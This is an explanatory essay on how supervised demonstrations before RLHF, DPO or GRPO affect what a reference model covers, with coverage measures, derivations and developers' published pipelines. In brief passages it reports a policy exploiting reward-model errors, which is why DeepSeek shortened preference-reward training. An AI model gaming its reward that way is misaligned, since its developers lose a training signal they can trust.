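# Supervised demonstrations before preference optimization: how they widen or narrow what the reference model covers

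## The training stages and what coverage means

Developers train a language model in stages. They first pre-train it on a large body of text, which teaches it to continue text plausibly but not necessarily usefully. They then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses written by a person or a stronger model. Finally, they optimize the model against some measure of quality. In preference optimization, people compare responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards, a program grades each response, for instance by running tests on code.

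The last training stage optimizes what developers actually want, but it mostly works on responses that the model itself produces, and it cannot reinforce a good response that the model never produces. One explanation for why demonstrations help is that they improve coverage, so that the model can produce good responses for later training to reinforce. However, a model that has imitated a narrow set of responses may rarely produce anything else. Assessing either claim requires a definition of coverage, and the literature has several, which can give different results for the same model.

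### Language models as policies

In RL, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model fits this description, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, set out. The situation is the prompt plus the tokens (words or word fragments) written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's distribution over its vocabulary, about 32,000 tokens in the LLaMA models they use as an example. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities:

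π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a response gets longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability of about 0.000035. Any exact string is therefore improbable, and the relevant quantity is usually the total probability of all acceptable responses, such as all the correct derivations of an answer. Most theoretical work ignores the token steps and treats a complete response as a single action.

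Pre-training and SFT minimize the same loss function, which raises the log-probability of all the text in the corpus during pre-training and of the demonstration responses during SFT. Chaudhari and colleagues call SFT the behaviorist approach. For example, the model copies good summaries without anyone having to state what makes them good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead tries to recover the standard behind people's judgments and then optimizes for it.

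### From comparisons to a reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, ran the full sequence on OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Contractors supplied demonstrations for SFT, which used about 13,000 training prompts. They then ranked four to nine model responses for each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model was trained to predict the rankings. The last stage needed only prompts, and it used 31,000. The model answered each prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and PPO (proximal policy optimization, an RL algorithm that limits the size of each update) used the score to adjust the model.

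A ranking has no scale, so something has to turn choices into numbers. The usual device is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each response a reward r and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). When two responses' rewards differ by one point, people choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and when they differ by two points, 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the r under which the recorded choices are most probable. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

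### The penalized objective and its solution

The RL stage looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over prompts x and responses y drawn from π. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts probability where the reference policy π_ref puts little. The reference is normally the SFT model, frozen. The KL weight β sets the price of moving away from it.

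Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on the kind of response it trained on, and an unrestrained policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. They also restate a solution that earlier work had derived:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum changes the reference only by multiplying its odds between any two responses to the same prompt by exp(reward gap / β). Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, calls the result a "reward-tilted reference" and notes that the tilt never adds responses outside the reference's support, the set of responses to which it gives nonzero probability.

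Direct preference optimization (DPO) exploits this formula by reading it backwards. A reward equals β · log(π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only gaps between rewards, so the prompt's term cancels, and the comparisons can train the policy directly. For pairs in which people preferred y_w to y_l, DPO minimizes the average of

−log σ( β · log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

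This removes both the separate reward model and the sampling during training. The penalized objective stays the same, but the model learns only from response pairs that somebody has already collected.

RL with checkable rewards keeps the sampling loop but replaces the reward model with a program. In *DAPO* (2025), an openly released training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, a response to a math problem earns 1 if its final answer matches the known one and −1 if it does not. The system has no KL penalty. Its developers considered the penalty unnecessary because they expected a model learning long chains of reasoning to move far from its starting point anyway. Lambert reports that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have no reference policy.

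The SFT model therefore has two roles that are easy to confuse. First, the policy begins as a copy of it, so the first responses scored in training are the SFT model's own. (In InstructGPT, most of the responses that people ranked came from SFT models too, so what those models tended to write also shaped the reward model.) Second, it is the fixed reference, which stays in the objective until the end of training, however far the policy has moved. Setting β to zero removes the reference role, but the policy still starts as a copy of the SFT model.

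### One rare response, worked through

Suppose a prompt has exactly one wanted response, with reward 1, while every other response has reward 0, and β = 0.1. The optimum then multiplies the odds of the wanted response by exp(10), about 22,000. If the reference model gives that response a probability of 0.001, its weight becomes 22.0 against 0.999 for all other responses combined, so its probability rises to about 96%. If the reference gives it a probability of 0.000001, its weight becomes 0.022 and its probability rises to about 2%. The chance of seeing the response at least once in 16 independent samples from the reference is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, where p is its probability under the reference.

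| Reference probability | Share in the optimum | Chance of appearing in 16 samples | Average samples until it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 96% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 2% | 0.0016% | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | it never does |

The zero row is a limiting case, because the softmax function at the end of a language model gives every token a probability above zero.

The first of two obstacles is that an overly narrow reference model can limit how much probability even the optimum gives the wanted response. If the reference probability is 0.000001, a perfect optimizer that knew every reward would still leave the response at 2%, because the KL penalty for raising it further would outweigh the gain in reward. Lowering β to 0.05 raises its probability to 99.8%, while at β = 1 even a response that started at 0.001 reaches only 0.27%.

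The other obstacle is that sampling may never find the response. When the wanted response starts with probability 0.001, the optimal policy almost always gives that response, yet 98.4% of groups of 16 samples do not contain it at the start of training. That figure depends on the starting policy and the number of samples, not on β.

The figure is also somewhat pessimistic, because real training spreads its samples over many prompts. *DAPO*'s runs used 512 prompts with 16 responses each, or 8,192 responses per round. If every prompt had a success probability of 0.001, a round would contain about eight successes. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, a success on one can also raise the odds on others. At a probability of 0.000001, the first success would take about 120 rounds on average.

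### When every sample fails

A missing success is costly because of how common algorithms turn scores into updates. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual choice for checkable rewards, draws a group of G responses to one prompt and gives each an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. If all G responses to a prompt fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of each advantage is zero. The standard deviation in the denominator is also zero, but implementations typically add a small constant to it, so each advantage is exactly 0, as *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) explains. The prompt then contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when every response succeeds.

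*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the size of the update when rewards are 0 or 1. If k of the G responses to a prompt are correct, the update points from the average incorrect response toward the average correct one, with the multiplier √(k(G − k))/G. For G = 16, the multiplier is 0 with no correct responses, 0.24 with one, and peaks at 0.5 with eight. The first correct response therefore brings the multiplier to almost half its maximum and adds more to it than any later one. A group produces no update if its responses are all correct or all incorrect, which happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate on the prompt. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, this comes to 44% of groups at G = 8.

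Leaving out the division by the standard deviation does not help. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the plain difference from the mean and still finds what it calls a dead zone of problems with almost no chance of success in a group. On its hard split of problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. *DAPO* filters out all-correct and all-failed groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full, which raised its score on the AIME 2024 math competition from 42 to 50. But the filter does not help with the hard prompts, and *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it steers training toward problems of medium difficulty.

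One can also stop subtracting the group's mean reward. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every correct response +1 and every incorrect one −1 regardless of the group, so a group with no correct responses still provides a training signal. That signal pushes the model away from its failures but doesn't indicate what the right answer is. Its expected effect on the success rate p depends on the gradient of p, which for a softmax policy is tiny when p is tiny.

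With a KL penalty, a group in which every response fails still produces a gradient, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) observes about all-unsafe groups in safety training. That gradient only pulls the policy back toward the reference. A reward gradient of exactly zero is mainly a problem with pass-or-fail rewards, because learned reward models give graded scores that rarely tie. With a learned reward model, a group of uniformly poor responses still produces an update toward the least poor of them.

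### Four measures of coverage

The simplest measure is **pass@k**, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a single response to a prompt is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and a benchmark score averages this over prompts. Higher is better. The 1.6% in the worked example is a pass@16.

**Response coverage** asks instead how long one must wait. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define it for a policy π as

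C_π = E[ 1 / π(optimal responses | x) ],

an average over prompts x, where the optimal responses are those with the highest reward available for x. Each term is the expected number of samples until an optimal response appears, so lower is better and 1 is perfect. The measure has a direct use in Best-of-N sampling, where one draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward: the chance that none of the N is optimal is at most C_π/N. With a response coverage of 50, a thousand samples per prompt miss at most 5% of the time.

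The **coverage profile** compares a model with a whole target distribution rather than with a set of best answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, write it for a target π and a model π̂ as

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y | x)/π̂(y | x) ≥ N ],

with y drawn from the target. In words, it is the share of the target's responses that the model underweights by a factor of at least N, so lower is better. A response with probability 0.1 under the target and 0.001 under the model counts against the model at N = 50 and does not count at N = 200. N can be read as a sampling budget, and Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N with roughly N samples falls short of the target's performance by an amount of the order of Cov_N. They also prove that maximum-likelihood training, the kind SFT uses, improves the profile. Computing it exactly requires the target's true probabilities, which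 nobody has for human-written text, though a teacher model can supply its own.

The **feature coverage coefficient**, D², is about learning the reward and not about finding responses. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, who write η for 1/β, define it as the smallest number such that, for every response y to every prompt x and every pair of candidate reward functions R and R′,

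(R(x, y) − R′(x, y))² ≤ D² · E_ref[ (R − R′)² ],

where E_ref averages over prompts and the reference policy's own responses. Suppose two candidates differ only in how they score responses that contain a table, by an amount δ, and 1% of the reference's responses contain one. Their average squared difference on the reference's samples is 0.01 · δ², but on any response with a table it is δ². D² is then at least 100, and preference data from this reference will be slow to settle what people think of tables. When the reward is linear in a vector of features φ, the condition becomes φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ ≤ D², where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the reference's samples. A direction in feature space that the reference seldom visits makes the left side large. A response that never appears can still be well covered in this sense, provided its features turn up in other responses.

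The measures capture different properties, so a model can improve on one and worsen on another. Suppose a model succeeds on two prompts with probabilities 0.5 and 0.01, and training moves these to 0.9 and 0.001. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, but average pass@100 falls from 82% to 55%. Response coverage worsens from 51 to about 500 because it averages the expected number of samples needed for a success, and the harder prompt accounts for most of that average. A reference model that gives the best response 99.99% of the time has nearly perfect response coverage, but its D² is at least 10,000 if some relevant feature appears only in the remaining 0.01% of responses.

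Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task with a checkable answer and found that the coverage profile could get worse even as the KL divergence from the data kept improving. KL is the mean of the log-ratio between target and model, and the profile measures its tail, so gains on common responses can hide losses on rare ones. Huang and colleagues construct a case, with exact gradients and a known reward, in which average reward rises at every step of the early phase while the probability of the optimal response falls toward zero.

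## What developers' published pipelines show

Developers were already putting demonstrations first when most of these measures were introduced. Their papers give several reasons for this order, only one of which is about coverage. Some of the same developers also built strong models with a much smaller SFT stage or none.

### Two early pipelines trained on human preferences

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Reddit users often add a short summary to their own long posts, so the researchers didn't need to commission demonstrations. After filtering, they had 123,169 posts with summaries and held out about 5% for validation. They fine-tuned models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on the rest. They then collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on the comparisons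 and ran PPO against it.

The SFT model served as the starting policy and the reference, wrote initial summaries for people to compare, and supplied the reward model's starting weights.

Evaluators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model optimized against human preferences to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. A purely supervised model ten times as large fell slightly short of the Reddit users, at 43%. Part of the difference comes from length, because the preference-optimized models wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explains about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training.

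InstructGPT extended the recipe from one task to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's interface. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers liked plain GPT-3 least, followed by GPT-3 with a prompt containing well-chosen examples, then the SFT model, and liked the model trained with PPO most. At 175 billion parameters, the largest size, labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to the prompted version 71% of the time. The prompt came from a small competition between two of the researchers, who each spent an hour writing candidates. It closed part of the gap, which suggests that GPT-3 could already produce some of the responses people wanted, given the right context.

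InstructGPT beat the SFT model with a win rate of 73.4%, which measures how much RL adds to SFT. The coverage explanation is about how much SFT helps the RL that follows. The main comparison doesn't measure this because it included no model trained with PPO directly from GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT model for 16 epochs (passes through the data), although its loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first. They kept going because the reward model's scores and the human ratings continued to improve, and they picked the final SFT model by its reward-model score. The worsening loss means that the model gave less probability, on average, to human responses it had not trained on, even as its own typical samples got better. This doesn't prove that coverage fell, because the average can worsen without the tail worsening. But it would have worried anyone who wanted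 breadth from SFT, whereas Ouyang and colleagues selected for good samples.

### Starting from a prompt

If a prompt can bring out much of the wanted behavior, developers can try training the model to behave as if the prompt were present, instead of using written demonstrations. Bai and colleagues (2022) made a starting model this way in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using a technique called context distillation.

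"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes how Anthropic added a prompt designed to elicit helpful, honest and harmless behavior to the start of many text sequences. Half of the sequences came from the pre-training data. The other half were StackExchange questions formatted as conversations, with a top-rated answer as the assistant's reply. Anthropic stored the model's token probabilities for these sequences, then fine-tuned the model to reproduce them without the prompt, using the KL divergence between the stored and new predictions as the loss. The resulting model behaves roughly as if the prompt were always there.

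Context distillation is still supervised training, but it affects coverage differently from SFT. SFT pushes probability toward the one token in the demonstration, while context distillation trains the model to match a distribution, so alternatives that were plausible under the prompted model can keep their share. But context distillation has no source of new responses, because its targets are the model's own predictions. The model therefore already had to be capable, at least when prompted, of any response that later preference training needed to find.

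### Starting from the base model

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without a supervised stage, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The company ran GRPO directly on the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with two checkable rewards. One was for a correct final answer or code that passed its tests, and the other was for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. A fixed template instructed the model to reason before answering. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 16 responses to each of 32 questions.

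Coverage was also the reason the developers skipped SFT. They hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored, and they argue that human solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model may benefit from writing down.

Accuracy on the AIME 2024 math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The starting figure helps explain why RL could start improving the model without SFT. If every training problem had a success rate of 15.6%, about 93% of groups of 16 responses would contain at least one correct answer. Success rates vary between problems, and many hard ones would have been far below the average, but some of the model's samples were clearly correct from the start.

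The KL penalty was also a weak constraint. DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.001. It also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, because long training moves the policy far from its starting point. The base model, from which training started, was therefore the reference for only the first 400 steps.

### What the cold start was meant to repair

R1-Zero solved problems well, but its output was unpleasant to read because it mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions because it had trained only on reasoning tasks. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a small SFT stage before RL, using a few thousand demonstrations they call "cold-start" data.

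Most of the reasoning in those demonstrations came from R1-Zero. The researchers sampled several solutions to each problem and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then used these rewrites as examples for rewriting more, and people checked the results. The demonstrations are written in the first person and in the same language as the question. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the motive for this style as "primarily product-driven" and says users find such reasoning more natural to follow.

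That is the current account, and earlier ones differ. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives the purpose as reducing instability early in RL. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, quotes DeepSeek's researchers as saying that they saw better performance than R1-Zero's when they started from data designed with human priors. It is hard to tell from outside how much weight readability, stability and performance each had in the developers' decision.

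DeepSeek's scores for intermediate checkpoints allow a rough comparison of RL with and without the demonstrations:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero (RL on the base model) | Dev1 (cold-start SFT only) | Dev2 (cold-start SFT, then RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| CNMO 2024 (math) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 |
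| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |

A few thousand demonstrations raised AIME accuracy from about 16% to 59% before any RL. After RL, the model with this cold start still scored below R1-Zero on AIME and well below it on CNMO, but clearly above it in programming and instruction-following.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT. The Dev2 run also had a reward for keeping to one language, which DeepSeek found slightly lowers performance. And the demonstrations were edited outputs from R1-Zero, the run without SFT, so the cold start trained a fresh copy of the base model on reasoning R1-Zero had already learned, with the writing cleaned up.

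### SFT stages in recent reports

Later developers have mostly kept the SFT stage, and some have made it very large. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of openly released models whose Think version goes through SFT, then DPO, then RL with checkable rewards. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which examines the 7-billion-parameter models, the Think version's SFT data contains about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The later stages use far fewer examples, with about 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for RL. For InstructGPT, by contrast, people wrote the demonstrations, which were the smallest of its three datasets.

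The Instruct version of Olmo 3, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, starts from the Think version's SFT checkpoint and trains on more than two million further demonstrations. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the same training recipe, reproduces the breakdown, which includes about 302,000 examples from WildChat (a collection of conversations with chatbots), 228,000 of tool use, 186,000 of Python programming and 137,000 of following precise instructions. Much of this data is meant to teach specific behaviors, such as calling a function, that users will expect whether or not RL follows.

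*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a more specific purpose for SFT, which is to teach "interleaved thinking". The model reasons, takes an action such as running a program, reads the result and reasons again, whereas conventional reasoning data puts all the thinking in a single block. The developers generated trajectories in the new pattern across chat, reasoning, code and office-type work, kept those that scored well on rewards for each domain, cleaned them, and used them for SFT as "a strong starting point" for RL. Some model could already produce every trajectory that survived the filtering, but SFT makes such trajectories common where they may have been rare.

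*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that operates graphical interfaces. Each demonstration is one step of a task and pairs the instruction, recent history and current screen with the reasoning and action to produce. The data covers frequent tasks, unusual requests and structured reasoning, and includes corrected actions for situations where the model had gone wrong. The stated aim is a stable initial policy that follows the action protocol and the expected reasoning layout before RL begins.

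Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model it released in 2026, with RL before SFT. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, the team first ran RL on the base model to make three specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then used SFT to distill the three into a single model, and finished with another round of RL to improve safety and style and reduce unnecessary refusals. *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a reader's notes on the technical report, adds that the team also distilled the model into itself during RL to restore or extend progress. The final model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, according to Microsoft AI (2026). SFT served here to merge abilities that RL had already developed, and that use gives no reason to put demonstrations first.

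### The reasons, sorted

Few developers argue directly that SFT makes wanted responses available for RL to sample. *ZenGen* (2026) does, for the narrow task of inferring what characters in a story believe and intend. Its developers fine-tune a model on a teacher model's reasoning traces to make operations such as tracking who knows what "available during generation", and they state that the goal goes beyond a standard format. RL then stabilizes what SFT introduced. MiniMax's phrase "strong starting point" could express the same idea, but it could equally mean better average quality.

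Format and readability are the more common reasons for starting with demonstrations, as in DeepSeek's cold start and Xiaomi's action protocol. These are usually separate from coverage, since a model can readily produce the right answer but express it badly. They overlap with coverage when the grader depends on the format. A phone can't carry out a malformed command, and a program that looks for an answer in a particular place will miss one written elsewhere. In those cases, teaching the format makes a rewarded response more likely, even though the model learns nothing about solving the problem.

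A third reason for SFT, keeping samples where the reward model is accurate, applies only to learned reward models. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both included the KL penalty with this in mind. SFT matters here because the penalty needs a reference worth staying close to, and because SFT models wrote much of the text that the labelers compared. This reason favors a reference whose samples resemble that text, which may conflict with broad coverage. DeepSeek's experience suggests that reward model errors are a real concern. In R1's final RL stage, the researchers used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model to exploit those errors.

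When rewards can be checked programmatically, reward-model accuracy is no longer a reason for SFT, yet developers usually keep the SFT stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing programmatic checks so that a noisy reward model could not dominate the training signal, but both of its RL runs still start from an SFT checkpoint. Developers must therefore have another reason to keep SFT in such pipelines, though it need not be coverage.

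The last reason is stability, which appears in the early account of DeepSeek's cold start and in Xiaomi's "stable initial policy". Developers rarely say what they mean by it. If RL is unstable because most groups of samples contain no success, the problem is coverage. If it is unstable because updates are too large or responses run on without ending, the problem is separate from coverage, and SFT might solve it without making any new solution more likely.

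### Why pipelines cannot settle the question

Reported gains at every stage, such as the Olmo 3 team's, show that each stage improved on the model it received, but not whether the last stage would have done as well without the first. Finding out takes a second run that omits the first stage and changes nothing else. Such runs are expensive, and a company that wants a good product has little reason to pay for them. Comparing related models doesn't answer the question either, because R1-Zero and R1 differ in rewards as well as in SFT, and Olmo 3's Instruct model builds on the Think model's demonstrations. Published pipelines are also a selected sample, since a developer whose attempt to skip SFT failed would probably have put the stage back and reported only the version that worked.

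Models that seem to do without demonstrations may have learned from similar material in pre-training. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that its base model's pre-training data included a large amount of mathematical and coding reasoning, and that some of the crawled web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers say this exposure let the base model generate plausible solutions, from which RL could pick out the good ones. No developer has stated the coverage explanation much more clearly. On this account, the coverage comes from pre-training, where a question followed by a worked answer teaches the model much the same thing as a demonstration in SFT.

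Microsoft AI avoided part of this problem by keeping text generated by language models out of pre-training, according to *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*. But Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1* page lists code, academic documents, books and web content on mathematics and science among the sources, and these very likely include many worked solutions by people. The Olmo 3 team ran RL directly on its own base model, whose training data is public, and removed overlaps between the RL problems and that data. This filter guards against memorized answers but leaves in place text that shows how to solve similar problems.

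Pretraining data sometimes includes demonstrations. For *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained their own base models on a mixture prepared for OLMo 2, an earlier Olmo model. The mixture includes FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. RL with checkable rewards, applied directly to the base model, gained much more on hard math problems when they added 10 billion tokens of text heavy in mathematics and reasoning than when they enlarged the model from 1 to 4 billion parameters. A model that skips SFT can therefore still have been trained on demonstrations, and how well it does under RL depends partly on how many there were.

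## Theory: how training on demonstrations adds coverage

### An idealized mixture

Published pipelines do not isolate what demonstrations contribute, but a short calculation shows what they could contribute in the best case. Suppose a developer could build the new reference policy by blending two policies exactly, with 99% of the old model and 1% of the demonstrator (the person or stronger model who writes the demonstrations):

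π_new(y | x) = 0.99 · π_old(y | x) + 0.01 · π_demo(y | x)

Neither term can be negative, so the blend gives each response at least 1% of the demonstrator's probability and at least 99% of the old model's. The demonstrator's probability for a response is therefore never more than 100 times the blend's, so the coverage profile of the blend against the demonstrator is zero for every N above 100.

This is a very good trade-off. In the earlier example, the old model gives the single wanted response a probability of 0.000001. If the demonstrator writes that response half the time, the blend gives it a probability of 0.005. The response's chance of appearing in 16 samples rises from 0.0016% to 7.7%, and its share of the penalized optimum at β = 0.1 rises from 2% to 99%.

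A developer could build this blend by keeping both models and picking one at random before each response. The chosen model has to write the whole response, because blending the two models' probabilities at every token would guarantee only 1% of the demonstrator's probability per token, and over 200 tokens that guarantee shrinks to practically zero.

Real SFT comes with no such guarantee. It learns from a finite set of the demonstrator's responses rather than the demonstrator's probabilities, and it has to generalize to new prompts. It also adjusts one set of weights that produces every response, so making the demonstrations more likely can lower an old response's probability by far more than 1%. The SFT loss is computed only on the demonstrations, so it doesn't directly penalize making old responses less likely. A developer could train toward the blend by mixing 99 samples from the old model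 with each demonstration, but a model fitted to finite data may still not match it.

### How well a fitted model covers its target

Chen and colleagues study how much of its target a fitted model covers. The training data are n sampled prompts, each with one response drawn from a data distribution π_D, which in SFT is the demonstrator. Maximum likelihood training then selects, from a class of models, the one that gives these n responses the highest total log-probability. The main results assume realizability, meaning that some model in the class matches π_D exactly. Chen and colleagues present the theory as an account of pre-training but note that splitting the data into prompts and responses makes it closer in spirit to SFT.

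The theory links the coverage profile to Best-of-N sampling for a task reward, such as a programmatic check, and does not involve preference comparisons. If a model's coverage profile Cov_M against a target policy is at most one half, then 2M · log(1/ε) samples per prompt are enough to bring the expected reward within Cov_M + ε of the target's. For M = 50 and ε = 0.01, that is 461 samples.

Chen and colleagues also prove a converse. For any model and any N, there is a reward on which Best-of-N falls short of the target by at least half of Cov_2N. The proof gives reward 1 to exactly those responses the model underweights by a factor of 2N or more, so N samples seldom include one. Because the result only guarantees that such a reward exists, Best-of-N may still do better on a particular task. They also say the minimal conditions for RL, as opposed to Best-of-N, remain unclear.

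The obvious way to guarantee coverage is through the KL divergence, which training already reduces. Since KL is an average of log-ratios, a small KL leaves room for only a few large ones. Chen and colleagues make this precise for N ≥ e:

Cov_N(π_D ‖ π̂) ≤ KL(π_D ‖ π̂) / log(N/e)

The coverage profile is a share, so a bound above 1 carries no information.

| N | Bound when KL = 2 | Bound when KL = 20 |
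|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.13 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.16 | 1.6 |

Even at KL = 2, the bound is useless for 16 samples and weak for 1,000. It gets weaker as responses get longer, because the KL of a response is the sum of its tokens' contributions. If each token adds 0.01, a 200-token response has a KL of 2 and a 2,000-token response has a KL of 20. At KL = 20, the bound is useless until N passes 1.3 billion. Taken at face value, it implies that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with response length.

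The inequality can't be improved much, because Chen and colleagues give a pair of models that nearly attains it. They also construct a very simple class of models in which, with probability at least one quarter, the KL after training on n responses of length H is at least H/(4n). A better guarantee therefore has to use how maximum likelihood picks a model, not only the KL it reaches.

### Why coverage can be good when KL is terrible

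Chen and colleagues explain the idea with one prompt and two responses, A and B, where the demonstrator writes B with a small probability p. The maximum-likelihood model gives B a probability equal to its frequency in the data.

Let p be 0.001. With 1,000 demonstrations, there is a 37% chance that B never appears. If it doesn't, the model gives B a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. But the coverage profile is only 0.001, because the model misses only one in a thousand of the demonstrator's responses, no matter how badly it underestimates that one. With 10,000 demonstrations, the observed frequency of B is at least half its true value about 97% of the time, in which case the profile is zero for every N above 2. In general, only rare responses are likely to be missing from the data, and a rare response adds little to the profile. In both situations, the profile stays below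 a constant divided by n.

The general theorem has the same structure. With high probability, and up to constant factors, the maximum-likelihood model satisfies

Cov_N ≤ C_fine / log N + C_coarse

Both terms measure how rich the class of models is relative to the number of demonstrations. C_fine is the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate every member of the class closely, divided by n, plus a small allowance for the approximation. C_coarse is calculated the same way but at a very coarse resolution, treating two models as the same unless their log-probabilities differ by an amount on the order of log N. It accounts for responses missing from the data, like B. As N grows, the first term shrinks because it is divided by log N, and the second shrinks because fewer models remain distinguishable.

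An example shows why maximum likelihood has this property. Suppose a model underweights 50 out of 1,000 demonstrations by a factor of at least 1,000. Its total log-probability on those 50 is then at least 50 × ln 1,000 ≈ 345 lower than the true distribution's. Training would select this model only if it made up the difference on the other 950 demonstrations, and a wrong model is extremely unlikely to fit random data that much better than the true distribution. A richer class contains more models that could do so by chance, which is why richness appears in the theorem.

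This is the sense in which coverage "generalizes faster" than cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that developers track as the loss, and it differs from KL only by an amount that does not depend on the model. Underestimating a response's probability by a factor of a billion instead of a thousand triples its contribution to KL but does not change its contribution to the coverage profile at N = 1,000.

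Neither term contains the response length explicitly, though length can enter through the richness of the class. For linear models with few parameters, the dependence on length is only logarithmic. For linear models with very many parameters, Chen and colleagues replace length with inherent variance, which roughly counts the tokens where the demonstrator could plausibly have chosen differently. Most tokens in real text are nearly determined by the previous ones, so inherent variance should usually be well below the response length, but in the worst case it is proportional to the length.

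The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact maximum. For a single pass of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm, Chen and colleagues construct cases where coverage does get worse in proportion to length. Rescaling each update by the size of its gradient removes this dependence. They suspect that Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales updates similarly, has the same benefit, but they have not proved it.

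A second experiment supports the claim about length. They trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 94% of the graphs only one path worked, and the model learned these quickly. In another 5%, half the layers offered a choice of two usable nodes, and the demonstrator chose between them by a rule that was too hard to learn. KL at the end of training grew linearly with the number of layers, while the coverage profile did not change. A model that guesses at each fork would produce this pattern. With 8 layers there are 4 forks, so it underweights the demonstrator's path by a factor of 16. With 24 layers there are 12 forks, and the factor is 4,096. Its KL on these graphs therefore triples, but it fails on the same 5% of graphs in both cases.

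### When a better fit means worse coverage

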